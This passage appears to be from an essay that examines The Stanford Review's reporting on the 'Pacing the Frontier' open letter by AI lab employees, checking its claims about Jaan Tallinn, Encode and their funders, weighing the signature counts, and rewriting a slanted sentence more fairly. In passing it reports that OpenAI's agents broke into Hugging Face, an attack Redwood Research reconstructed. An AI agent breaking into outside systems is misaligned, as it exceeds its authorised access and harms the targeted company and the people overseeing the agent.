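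The last step is hard because so many people have a financial stake in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. Many people who oppose a slowdown would lose money from one. Disqualifying everyone who owns AI shares from the debate would exclude many economists, journalists and members of Congress, and most people with a pension. It makes more sense to ask how large someone's stake is and whether it could plausibly affect what they say.

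### What The Stanford Review got right and wrong

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter, appeared on 28 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An early version had 1,171 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow down together did not exist.

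The Stanford Review described *Pacing the Frontier* as 1,300 employees calling on the government to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, which would make a slowdown possible but is not a request for one now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that the tools were for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary".

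The *Review*'s version has some basis, because some signatories did want to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote next to his signature that people had to coordinate to slow the race if they wanted to survive. But the published comments show that the signatories disagreed with one another, as The Decoder pointed out. Attributing Gao's opinion to all of them makes the letter seem more radical than it was, and more useful to a story about a coordinated slowdown campaign.

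Readers can check most of the *Review*'s claims about people and money against public records. The main records are the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page and its grant record for Encode, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website, and Encode's *Donate* page.

| Claim in The Stanford Review | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the organisation of the letter | Correct |
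| Tallinn founded and currently leads the Future of Life Institute | He is one of five founders and sits on its board. Anthony Aguirre is president and chief executive, and Max Tegmark is chair |
| Tallinn founded and currently leads the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Andrew Critch established it with Tallinn's support. Ethan Ashkie heads the company that supports its grant rounds |
| Both organisations have funded Encode | Correct. The fund recommended $50,000 in its 2024 round and $516,000 in its 2025 round, and the institute listed a $250,000 grant in February 2025 |
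| Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which got $17.9 million from FTX's charitable arm | FTX collapsed in 2022, and by the *Review*'s own dates Hedley was there from 2024 to 2025 |

The *Review*'s mistakes about Tallinn weaken its case but don't destroy it. He is connected to both funders, as the fund's main donor and one of the institute's five board members. But the *Review* describes him as in charge of both, which makes two grants look like one person's decision. The fund says a changing group of independent assessors recommends its grants, guided by donors' priorities. Tallinn clearly has influence, but the public record doesn't show that he chose Encode for this letter, and the grants were for general support in the two years before it.

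Evidence can also mislead by what it leaves out, as with the ten tests. Encode names seven institutional funders, but the *Review* mentioned only the two with ties to effective altruism. The others include the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan started. Encode also says it refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies, though it accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees. A fair article would have reported this policy and pointed out that it doesn't exclude an investor like Tallinn.

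Some of the other links are too weak to support any conclusion. The *Review* cites people's accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can open, and reports whom the founder of Redwood Research used to date. Neither helps a reader decide whether Redwood accurately reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's records would.

### Did the network's interests shape the letter?

The *Review* suggests that effective altruists may be pursuing AI safety to distract people from their own "ultimate motives". It never says what those motives are, so the theory doesn't predict anything. A more testable version would be that Tallinn's shares in Anthropic shaped the letter, and that Encode used the letter to help the company.

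In 2025 Encode kept supporting New York's RAISE Act after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had criticised the bill, although on that theory Encode would be expected to avoid conflict with Anthropic. The letter also covers Anthropic, since it is about pacing AI development across the whole frontier. That would suit Anthropic if it wanted its rivals to slow down too, but it would suit the rivals for the same reason.

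The signatures are harder to interpret. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab, or 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent of the companies' respective staff on LinkedIn. Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. That would happen if the letter served Anthropic's interests, and also if people who worry about AI prefer to work there. But just over half of the signatories in the count, 549 people, worked for Anthropic's competitors, and it is hard to see why they would sign a letter designed to hurt their own employers.

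Supporters shouldn't make too much of the signatures either. About 96 percent of the three companies' employees hadn't signed by that evening, though many of them work in sales or other jobs far from AI research. The people who did sign had probably read the same reports and talked to each other, so their thousand judgments weren't independent. Signing also carried little risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day. The letter is better evidence that senior staff commonly worry about automated AI research than that their worry is justified.

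The *Review* has firmer evidence of planning in Jacob Coxon's case. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account that was less than a week old. He had obviously arranged the interview in advance, as people with important news often do. That doesn't make his account of why he left less credible.

One planned announcement is far from enough to show that there was a premeditated campaign from July to September. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that people in AI safety had argued among themselves about whether to build a mass movement, and whether to talk to politicians like Bernie Sanders or broadcasters like Tucker Carlson. She thought that public anger about data centres had combined with new fears about AI agents. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attacked the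 letter for "softpedaling" the danger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list shows $1.6 million from Tallinn for the institute, so two of Tallinn's grantees publicly disagreed about the letter. These disagreements don't rule out coordination, but the people involved don't seem to have been following a set plan.

The *Review* also doesn't answer the letter's argument, and even concedes that the recommendations "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk". A critic could answer the argument by denying that AI research is close to automation, or by claiming that competition between companies makes people safer. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make it difficult to tell whether anyone had slowed down. That objection would be just as strong if Tallinn had donated nothing.

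### The same tie in two sentences

Here is a weak sentence about Tallinn's money:

> Encode AI, the group behind the AI slowdown letter, is bankrolled by Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn.

Readers will probably conclude that Tallinn pays for most of Encode's work, that Encode wrote the letter and that Anthropic benefits. The sentence contains no evidence for any of these. A fairer version is longer:

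In 2025, a fund recommended giving $516,000 to Encode AI, which helped to organise the letter. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has invested in Anthropic. Encode says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it supported a New York safety bill that an Anthropic co-founder had criticised.

Readers still learn about the tie, and some will decide that $516,000 is enough to make them suspicious. They can also look up the grant and the bill themselves. In a short headline, "AI letter's organiser received money from Anthropic investor" is accurate, provided the article gives the rest.

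*The Stanford Review* deserves the same treatment. The technology investor Peter Thiel co-founded it in 1987, and David Sacks was later one of its editors. It would be fairer to mention these ties and add that the *Review* correctly identified two of Encode's funders but wrongly reported that Tallinn leads them both. A defender of the letter could write only that "a newspaper with ties to Silicon Valley investors has attacked AI safety", which would be true but wouldn't tell readers whether the attack was right.
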